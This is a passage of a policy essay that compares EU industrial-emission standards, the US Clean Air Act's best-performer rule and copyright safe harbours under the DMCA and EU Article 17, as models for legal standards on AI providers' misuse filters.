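Large combustion plants, most of them power stations, show how slow the Seville process can be. The EU published a reference document on them in 2006 and began to revise it in 2011. The Commission adopted the new conclusions in 2017, and existing plants had to comply by August 2021, ten years after the revision began. Poland challenged the 2017 decision in court, and in January 2021 the EU's General Court annulled it because member states had voted under the wrong rule. The court kept the limits in force until the Commission could adopt them again, which it did that November. If a standard for AI misuse filters were begun today and took as long, it would not bind existing providers until 2036.

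Industry also has a strong presence in the working groups. In 2015, Greenpeace found that 183 of the 352 members of the group for large combustion plants worked for the companies concerned or their lobby groups. The people who run power stations know most about what their filters can do, so their presence does not prove that the limits were too weak. But they also decide which data to offer and can prolong the discussion. In 1981, Benda worried that the rules written by expert committees largely determine the state of technology in practice and may freeze it. He wanted such committees to balance scientific expertise and include minority opinions, not to represent social groups as a parliament does. The Seville groups are closer to the arrangement he warned against, although environmental organisations can at least see the data and object.

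Large combustion plants in the EU nevertheless released over 80% less sulphur dioxide and dust in 2020 than in 2004. Part of this fall came from burning less coal, which had other causes, including the carbon price and cheaper renewable energy. Emissions per unit of fuel also fell, so cleaner operation probably accounts for a good part of the improvement. It is harder to say how much of that is due to the Seville limits, because earlier EU laws had already set limits for these plants.

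Before the EU revised the directive, authorities tended to write the most lenient figure in the range into the permit, so a range of 10 to 20 became a limit of 20. *Directive (EU) 2024/1785 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires them to consider the whole range and set the strictest limit that the particular plant can achieve with the best available techniques. If an operator could reach 13, its limit should be 13. An operator can again argue that nothing better is possible, but this is less dangerous to the public because it must support the argument with evidence about its own plant before the authority issues the permit. Even if the argument succeeds, the operator normally cannot exceed 20.

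The revision also requires emissions to fall "continuously" and adds human health and climate protection to the definition of "best". For the most serious breaches, the maximum fine must be at least 3% of the operator's annual turnover in the EU, and people whose health suffers because of a breach can claim compensation. In return, a plant that needs a fundamental rebuild can have up to eight years to comply instead of four.

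Member states had to write these changes into national law by 1 July 2026, and by then the EU was already reconsidering some of them. Κωστάκη (2026), in *Συμβούλιο ΕΕ*, reported in June that national governments had agreed a negotiating position on simpler rules for industrial emissions, with the stated aim of cutting unjustified administrative costs while keeping environmental standards high. Lawmakers voted on the package on 1 December. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, accuses them of using simplification as a "Trojan horse" (*EU lawmakers weaken pollution protections in Omnibus setback*, 2026). Either way, industry can seek weaker rules from the legislature as well as from the experts in Seville.

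### The American rule: the average of the best 12%

The US Clean Air Act uses a formula where the Seville groups negotiate. For hazardous air pollutants such as mercury and benzene, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set a limit for existing plants at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of plants for which it has data. The EPA may go further if the cost is reasonable, but it cannot use cost to justify a weaker limit. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant.

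In this invented industry of 100 factories, the 12 cleanest are in the first two rows.

| Number of factories | Emissions of each, in grams per tonne of product | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 8 | 16 | 128 |
| 48 | 54 | 2,592 |
| 40 | 81 | 3,240 |

The average factory emits 60 grams per tonne. The 12 cleanest average 14, so 14 becomes the minimum standard. Only four factories already meet it, and even eight of the 12 leaders have to improve slightly. If every factory above 14 comes down to exactly 14, and they all make the same amount, total emissions fall by 77%. (In practice the EPA sets the figure somewhat higher, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day.)

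The standard comes entirely from existing practice, but it is more than four times as strict as average practice. A factory emitting 54 grams cannot defend itself by arguing that most of its competitors emit at least as much. It would also struggle to argue that a plant like its own cannot reach 14 grams. In *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. EPA* (2001), a federal appeals court held that the minimum must reflect what the best performers actually achieve, even if some plants could not match them using the same technology.

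The four cleanest factories have less to worry about, because they already comply and the minimum standard does not tighten automatically as the industry improves. The EPA must review each standard every eight years, but the courts have not required it to recalculate the average. If it recalculated the average here, the new minimum would be about 12.7 grams.

Congress started with technology because limits based on health risk had proved hard to set. From 1970 the Clean Air Act required the EPA to limit hazardous pollutants to levels that protected health with an "ample margin of safety". For substances that may cause cancer at any dose, this seemed to require zero emissions, and the agency spent years arguing about risk. By 1990 it had regulated only seven pollutants. Congress then listed 189 and told the EPA to start from what the best plants were already doing. A rule based on the best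 existing practice provides some protection while people still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

Congress also required the EPA to examine the remaining risk within eight years of setting a technology standard, and to tighten the standard if necessary. The EPA generally treats a lifetime cancer risk above about 100 in a million for the most exposed person as unacceptable, without considering cost or feasibility. Even the best performer in the industry can therefore fail at this second stage. Suppose the people living closest to one of the invented factories still face a risk of 300 in a million when it emits 14 grams. If risk is proportional to emissions, the factory must cut its emissions to about 4.7 grams, less than half of what the cleanest factory in the country emits.

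The EPA has seldom found a remaining risk unacceptable, but it did so in its 2024 rule for plants that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. The defence can return through another clause of the act, which lets the president exempt a plant for up to two years if the technology needed to comply "is not available" and national security justifies the exemption. In July 2025 President Trump used it for about 40 sterilisation plants. That April he had exempted dozens of coal-fired power stations from tighter limits on toxic metals, although the EPA had found a year earlier that most of the coal fleet could already meet the limit on particles. The clause requires the president to determine that the technology is unavailable, but no independent body has to agree.

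### How far AI providers could work under these rules

The 12% rule would not transfer easily to an industry as small as frontier AI. For industries with fewer than 30 plants, the Clean Air Act uses the average of the best five instead. If only 5 to 15 companies develop the most capable models, the best five might be all of them.

Suppose ten providers' filters let through 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 40, 60, 80, 90 and 100 of every 10,000 serious attempts at misuse. The average is 40, and the five best average 6. A limit of 6 would force seven companies to improve, which would be worthwhile. The invented provider, with the best filter, would pass at 2. But if attackers made 20,000 attempts a year, four would still succeed, and judging whether four was too many would require a second test like Article 18 or the American review of remaining risk.

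The more serious difficulty is that AI safeguards are harder to measure than emissions. An instrument in a chimney can record sulphur dioxide every minute, and a working group can compare hundreds of plants on the same scale, but a filter's pass rate depends on who is attacking it. Testers could agree on a standard set of attacks and publish ranges like those from Seville, which would add a binding element to the proposed register of state-of-the-art AI safeguards. Unlike sulphur dioxide, however, attackers adapt when a provider installs a new filter, so a range based on last year's attacks could be out of date before it took effect.

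Even a perfect record proves little about the risk of catastrophe. A regulator relying on experience alone would need about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that a model has less than a one in 1,000 chance a year of contributing to one. Fifteen providers with one model each would take 200 years to accumulate that much experience, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

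Nuclear regulators have the same problem. They estimate the probability of an accident from the failure rates of parts they can test, such as pumps and valves. International advisers set a target for existing reactors of no more than one severely damaged core in about 10,000 years of reactor operation. By the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a total of roughly 14,500 years and at least five cores had melted, or one in 2,900 years. The reactors differed greatly in design, so this record does not refute the estimate for any one of them. But AI developers have no equivalent of parts with known failure rates, so their estimates of rare disasters deserve less trust than the nuclear industry's.

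The Kalkar rule is harder to apply to AI because an authority cannot easily say that harm is "practically excluded" if it cannot estimate the probability of that harm. This difficulty does not strengthen the state-of-the-art defence, because an authority that cannot measure the remaining risk can still examine what a model can do and restrict who uses it until better evidence exists.

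## Online copyright: safe harbours that depend on technical measures and diligence

Since 1998, American copyright law has offered internet companies immunity, the strongest legal protection for compliance. Someone who posts a pirated film on a video site infringes copyright, and a court may also hold the site responsible. Damages can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement is wilful, so a site with millions of users could face ruinous claims. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) limited this liability for companies that cooperate with copyright owners. Congress expected the two sides to agree on technology for detecting and preventing piracy. In 2019, the EU instead made large platforms liable unless they prove they made best efforts to prevent infringement.

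### Whom section 512 protects

Section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* contains four safe harbours for companies that carry data (such as internet access providers), store temporary copies, host what users upload, or link to other sites. A company that qualifies owes no damages, costs or lawyers' fees for its users' infringements, although a court can still order it, for example, to close a particular account.

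A host must promptly remove material once it knows that the material is infringing or receives a proper notice from the copyright owner. It must not profit directly from infringement it has the right and ability to control. An access provider has nothing to remove, because the files are on its subscribers' computers. The statute does not generally require these companies to look for infringement, so a video site with no filter can qualify for the safe harbour if it responds to notices promptly.

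Two further conditions apply to all four safe harbours. The company must accommodate "standard technical measures" and not interfere with them, and it must have and reasonably implement a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances. A company that fails either condition loses the immunity and has to defend itself like any other defendant, but it is not automatically liable.

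The safe harbours cover only copyright claims, so they would not help the hypothetical AI provider against the hospital's patients. If Congress gave AI providers immunity for their users' misuse on the same two conditions, the provider's filter would count towards immunity only if the industry had recognised it as a standard measure. However good its filter, the provider would lose immunity if it kept serving users it had repeatedly caught misusing its system.

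### The standard measures that nobody agreed on

A standard technical measure is one that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. It must come from a "broad consensus of copyright owners and service providers" in an open process involving several industries. It must also be available to anyone on reasonable terms and not impose substantial costs on service providers. The required technology could therefore advance without new legislation, as it can under a state-of-the-art duty.

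In December 2022, 24 years after the DMCA became law, the U.S. Copyright Office (2022) reported to two senators that this process had never produced a recognised measure. Most of the companies and groups it consulted thought that no existing measure qualified, though a few thought that fingerprinting, which compares uploads with a database of reference files, already did.

Copyright owners blamed the incentives. The condition requires nothing of a service provider until a measure is recognised, and a measure needs providers' agreement to become recognised. Suppose accommodating a measure would cost a platform $2 million a year. If the platform helps to create a consensus, it will be paying that amount for an immunity it now has for free. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted that the rule "may inadvertently discourage" providers from cooperating. A platform with a good filter of its own may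 also hold out because it prefers to keep the filter to itself or license it on restrictive terms.

Amazon, Google and others replied that the internet had become too varied for common standards and that voluntary tools worked better. This is partly true, since a tool for recognising songs is useless to a site that hosts photographs. The statute is also unclear about whether photographers would have to agree to a measure for sound recordings. But voluntary tools do not remove the incentive to hold out against a common standard. Congress's committees had cited copy protection for DVDs as a model, but the film industry owned major patents on that technology, so other companies had to negotiate. Copyright owners had no similar leverage over online platforms.

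Even if a measure had been recognised, platforms would have had to do fairly little, because the U.S. Copyright Office interprets "accommodate" as letting copyright owners use a measure, not as a duty to install it. The Office recommended that Congress define consensus as substantial agreement among the industries directly affected, which would make it harder for a few companies to block a measure. It did not recommend having the government choose the measures, and said it lacked the resources and breadth of expertise to do so itself. The film studios supported a government process but warned that it could create a "lowest common denominator" for platforms already doing more.

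The EU's process for industrial emissions avoids this deadlock because the Commission can adopt binding limits even if some companies object. If an AI safe harbour depended on safeguards that AI providers first had to agree on, providers would have the same reason as the platforms to withhold agreement, in addition to the money they already save by adopting better filters slowly.

### A policy that existed mainly on paper

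The condition on repeat infringers has had more effect, because a court can apply it without waiting for an industry to agree. The music publisher BMG sued Cox, an internet access provider with about 4.5 million subscribers, in 2014. Cox had a detailed policy for responding to notices about a subscriber:

| Notice | Cox's response |
|---|---|
| 1st | None |
| 2nd to 7th | A warning by email |
| 8th and 9th | Access limited to a warning page until the subscriber clicked to acknowledge it |
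| 10th and 11th | Service suspended until the subscriber spoke to a technician |
| 12th | Service suspended until the subscriber spoke to a specialised technician |
| 13th | Service suspended, and termination considered for the first time |

Cox counted no more than one notice per subscriber per day and reset the count every six months. It also deleted millions of notices from BMG's agent unread, because they contained offers to settle for $20 or $30.

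How Cox handled termination, the last step of its process, decided the case. Judge Motz (2018), in *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Inc*, quoted a manager's explanation that once Cox had terminated a customer, it had met its obligation under the safe harbour and could "start over". Another email summarised the practice as "DMCA = reactivate". Until September 2012, Cox reactivated every subscriber it had terminated for infringement, and then it almost stopped terminating anyone. Over the next two years it issued more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions but only 21 terminations, at least 17 of which involved customers who had paid late or used too much bandwidth.

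The federal appeals court confirmed that Cox had lost the safe harbour because it had not reasonably implemented its policy. Cox had to prove that it qualified, but it could not show a single case in which it had followed through on a final warning to a subscriber. The court still ordered a new trial on BMG's $25 million award because of errors in the jury instructions.

Stanford CIS (2018), a research centre on internet law, noted that the court did not criticise the thirteen-notice limit as too generous. ICLE, a think tank that favours stronger enforcement, complains that courts have interpreted the condition loosely. On this reading, a company can choose a lenient policy as long as it follows that policy, much as a Californian AI developer can write an undemanding safety framework. An AI provider that promised to ban users after five attempts at serious misuse, but kept its highest-paying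 customers, would be in Cox's position however good its filter was.

### What the Supreme Court left of the incentive

Losing the safe harbour ultimately mattered less than Cox had feared. In 2018, Sony and other record companies sued Cox over infringements in 2013 and 2014, a period for which the BMG ruling had already denied it the safe harbour. Ochoa (2026) reports in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices in those two years. Over the same period, Cox terminated 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for non-payment. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion for infringements of about 10,000 works.

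On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the finding of liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. To prove that intent, the copyright owner must show that the company encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing that particular subscribers keep infringing is not enough. The record companies argued that this rule would leave the safe harbours with no effect, but the court answered that they are only defences and do not create liability.

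The policy that had failed to earn Cox immunity helped it under this test. Ochoa quotes the majority as observing that Cox had discouraged infringement by sending warnings, suspending services and terminating accounts. The quality of a company's technology matters even less. In its 2005 *Grokster* judgment, the Supreme Court treated a file-sharing company's failure to develop filters as a sign of bad intent, but said that this would not be enough by itself.

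Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but warned that access providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability", and so have little reason to comply with the DMCA. A rough calculation supports her. Suppose compliance costs an access provider $5 million a year. If, without the safe harbour, it would have a 2% chance each year of having to pay $1 billion, the safe harbour is worth $20 million a year. If the judgment cuts that chance to 0.1%, the safe harbour is worth only $1 million a year, and a company interested only in money would stop complying.

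Copyright owners behaved as if the threat had largely gone. Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that record companies dropped their cases against the access providers Verizon and Altice within weeks. RCN, another provider, says that every other such case against an American access provider is over. Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, objects that the decision "did not tell ISPs to ignore infringement". That is correct, but it does not answer Sotomayor's concern that providers would lose a reason to act.

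Companies that host files still have a good reason to comply. Ochoa points out that they can be liable for infringing directly, or for profiting from infringement they could have controlled, and neither claim requires intent. The law firm Perkins Coie expects most service providers to keep following the DMCA as an extra layer of protection (*Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*). Congress could restore the incentive by widening liability or making some of the conditions compulsory. At a House hearing on 30 June, lawmakers and witnesses called for an update to the DMCA, according to Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026).

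A safe harbour for AI would likewise change little if providers faced no serious risk of liability without it.

### The EU's best-efforts defence

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, the same directive whose opt-outs AI providers must identify with state-of-the-art technologies, starts from liability. It applies to platforms that make large amounts of users' uploads available and organise and promote them for profit. Such a platform needs permission from copyright owners for what its users post. Without permission it is liable, unless it proves that it:

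- made its best efforts to obtain permission;
- made its best efforts, under "high industry standards of professional diligence", to keep out specific works that copyright owners had identified;
- promptly removed infringing material after a sufficiently substantiated notice, and made its best efforts to keep it from reappearing.

A recital adds that courts should consider best industry practices, the effectiveness of the platform's measures, their cost and the "evolving state of the art". The standard therefore takes account of both current industry practice and what the industry could do. Because the standard is "high", platforms should not be able to defend a weak filter by showing that everyone uses it.

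A platform would have a strong answer to the second requirement if no better filter existed. If users speed up a song slightly and no available filter can recognise it, a platform that had the best filter has probably made its best efforts. It would escape liability altogether if it had also sought a licence and responded properly to notices. Under the same rule, the hypothetical AI provider would owe the injured patients nothing if it had also acted on every warning. A complete defence is easier to accept for copyright than in the hospital case, because a missed song usually causes lost income.

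Article 17's best-efforts standard depends on a platform's size and audience and on the cost of suitable tools. A platform less than three years old with annual turnover below €10 million only has to seek permission and respond to notices. Once it has more than five million visitors a month, it must also try to keep removed works from reappearing.

### When a stricter filter breaks the law

Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the filtering obligations, arguing that they restricted freedom of expression. In April 2022, in case C-401/19, the court agreed that large platforms would in practice have to scan uploads automatically before publication, and that this restricted users' freedom of expression. It upheld Article 17 anyway, because the legislature had included enough safeguards.

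The court interpreted those safeguards strictly. A filter that could block lawful uploads because it cannot adequately distinguish them from unlawful ones is incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms also do not have to block material if they would need to make their own legal assessment to know whether it infringes, as they might with a parody. The directive requires only best efforts to stop infringement, but platforms must ensure that their cooperation with copyright owners does not make lawful uploads unavailable.

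This changes which filter is the best. Suppose a platform receives 10 million uploads a day, of which 100,000 infringe copyright:

| | Infringing uploads missed | Lawful uploads blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter A** catches 98% of infringing uploads and wrongly blocks 1% of lawful ones | 2,000 | 99,000 |
| **Filter B** catches 95% of infringing uploads and wrongly blocks 0.01% of lawful ones | 5,000 | 990 |

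Filter A catches more piracy than filter B, but it blocks more lawful uploads than infringing ones. A platform that chose filter B could defend the choice by citing the judgment, even though filter A would have stopped 3,000 more infringements a day. Germany's implementing law makes a similar trade-off by presuming that certain short extracts, such as up to 15 seconds of a film or song, are lawful when a user combines them with other material. Platforms must generally leave these extracts online while they deal with any complaint.

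An AI provider could use the same reasoning to defend a filter that lets hospital security staff do their work. The argument would be weaker than the platform's, because the court was balancing free expression against copyright, not against people's safety.

### What platforms did

The largest platforms had built filters before Article 17 existed. YouTube introduced Content ID, its fingerprinting system, in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion. The DMCA did not require Content ID, but the system let copyright owners earn advertising revenue from users' uploads instead of having them removed.

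YouTube's figures show how many mistakes such a system can make. In the first half of 2021, copyright owners made about 722 million claims through Content ID. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them and won about 60% of the disputes, which amounts to about 2.2 million mistaken claims. The true number is probably higher, because some uploaders do not know they can object or are afraid to. However, most claims redirected advertising revenue and left the video online, so these figures do not measure over-removal.

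Evidence on removal notices is more direct. In 2016, Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield published a study of a sample from more than 108 million automated requests, most of them for the removal of Google search results. They found that nearly 30% were of questionable validity and about 4% targeted material that did not match the work in question. Article 17's added effect is harder to measure because the main filters were already running and several countries implemented the directive late, including Poland, which did so only in 2024.

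Filtering also favours companies that already own the technology. Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on Content ID. That is five cents per user for a platform with two billion users, but building an equivalent would cost a rival with five million users $20 per user. Smaller platforms can license a filter from a specialist company, but they then depend on its prices. Some groups complained to the U.S. Copyright Office that independent artists face a similar disadvantage because they often cannot use platforms' proprietary tools, while large copyright owners negotiate access and a share of the revenue.

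Google nevertheless campaigned against Article 17, so it evidently did not think this advantage outweighed the new liability. The advantage still matters to anyone defining "high industry standards". If a court set the standard by what YouTube can do, a smaller platform would have to buy a comparable filter or rely on the proportionality rule without being sure before trial how much less the court would accept.
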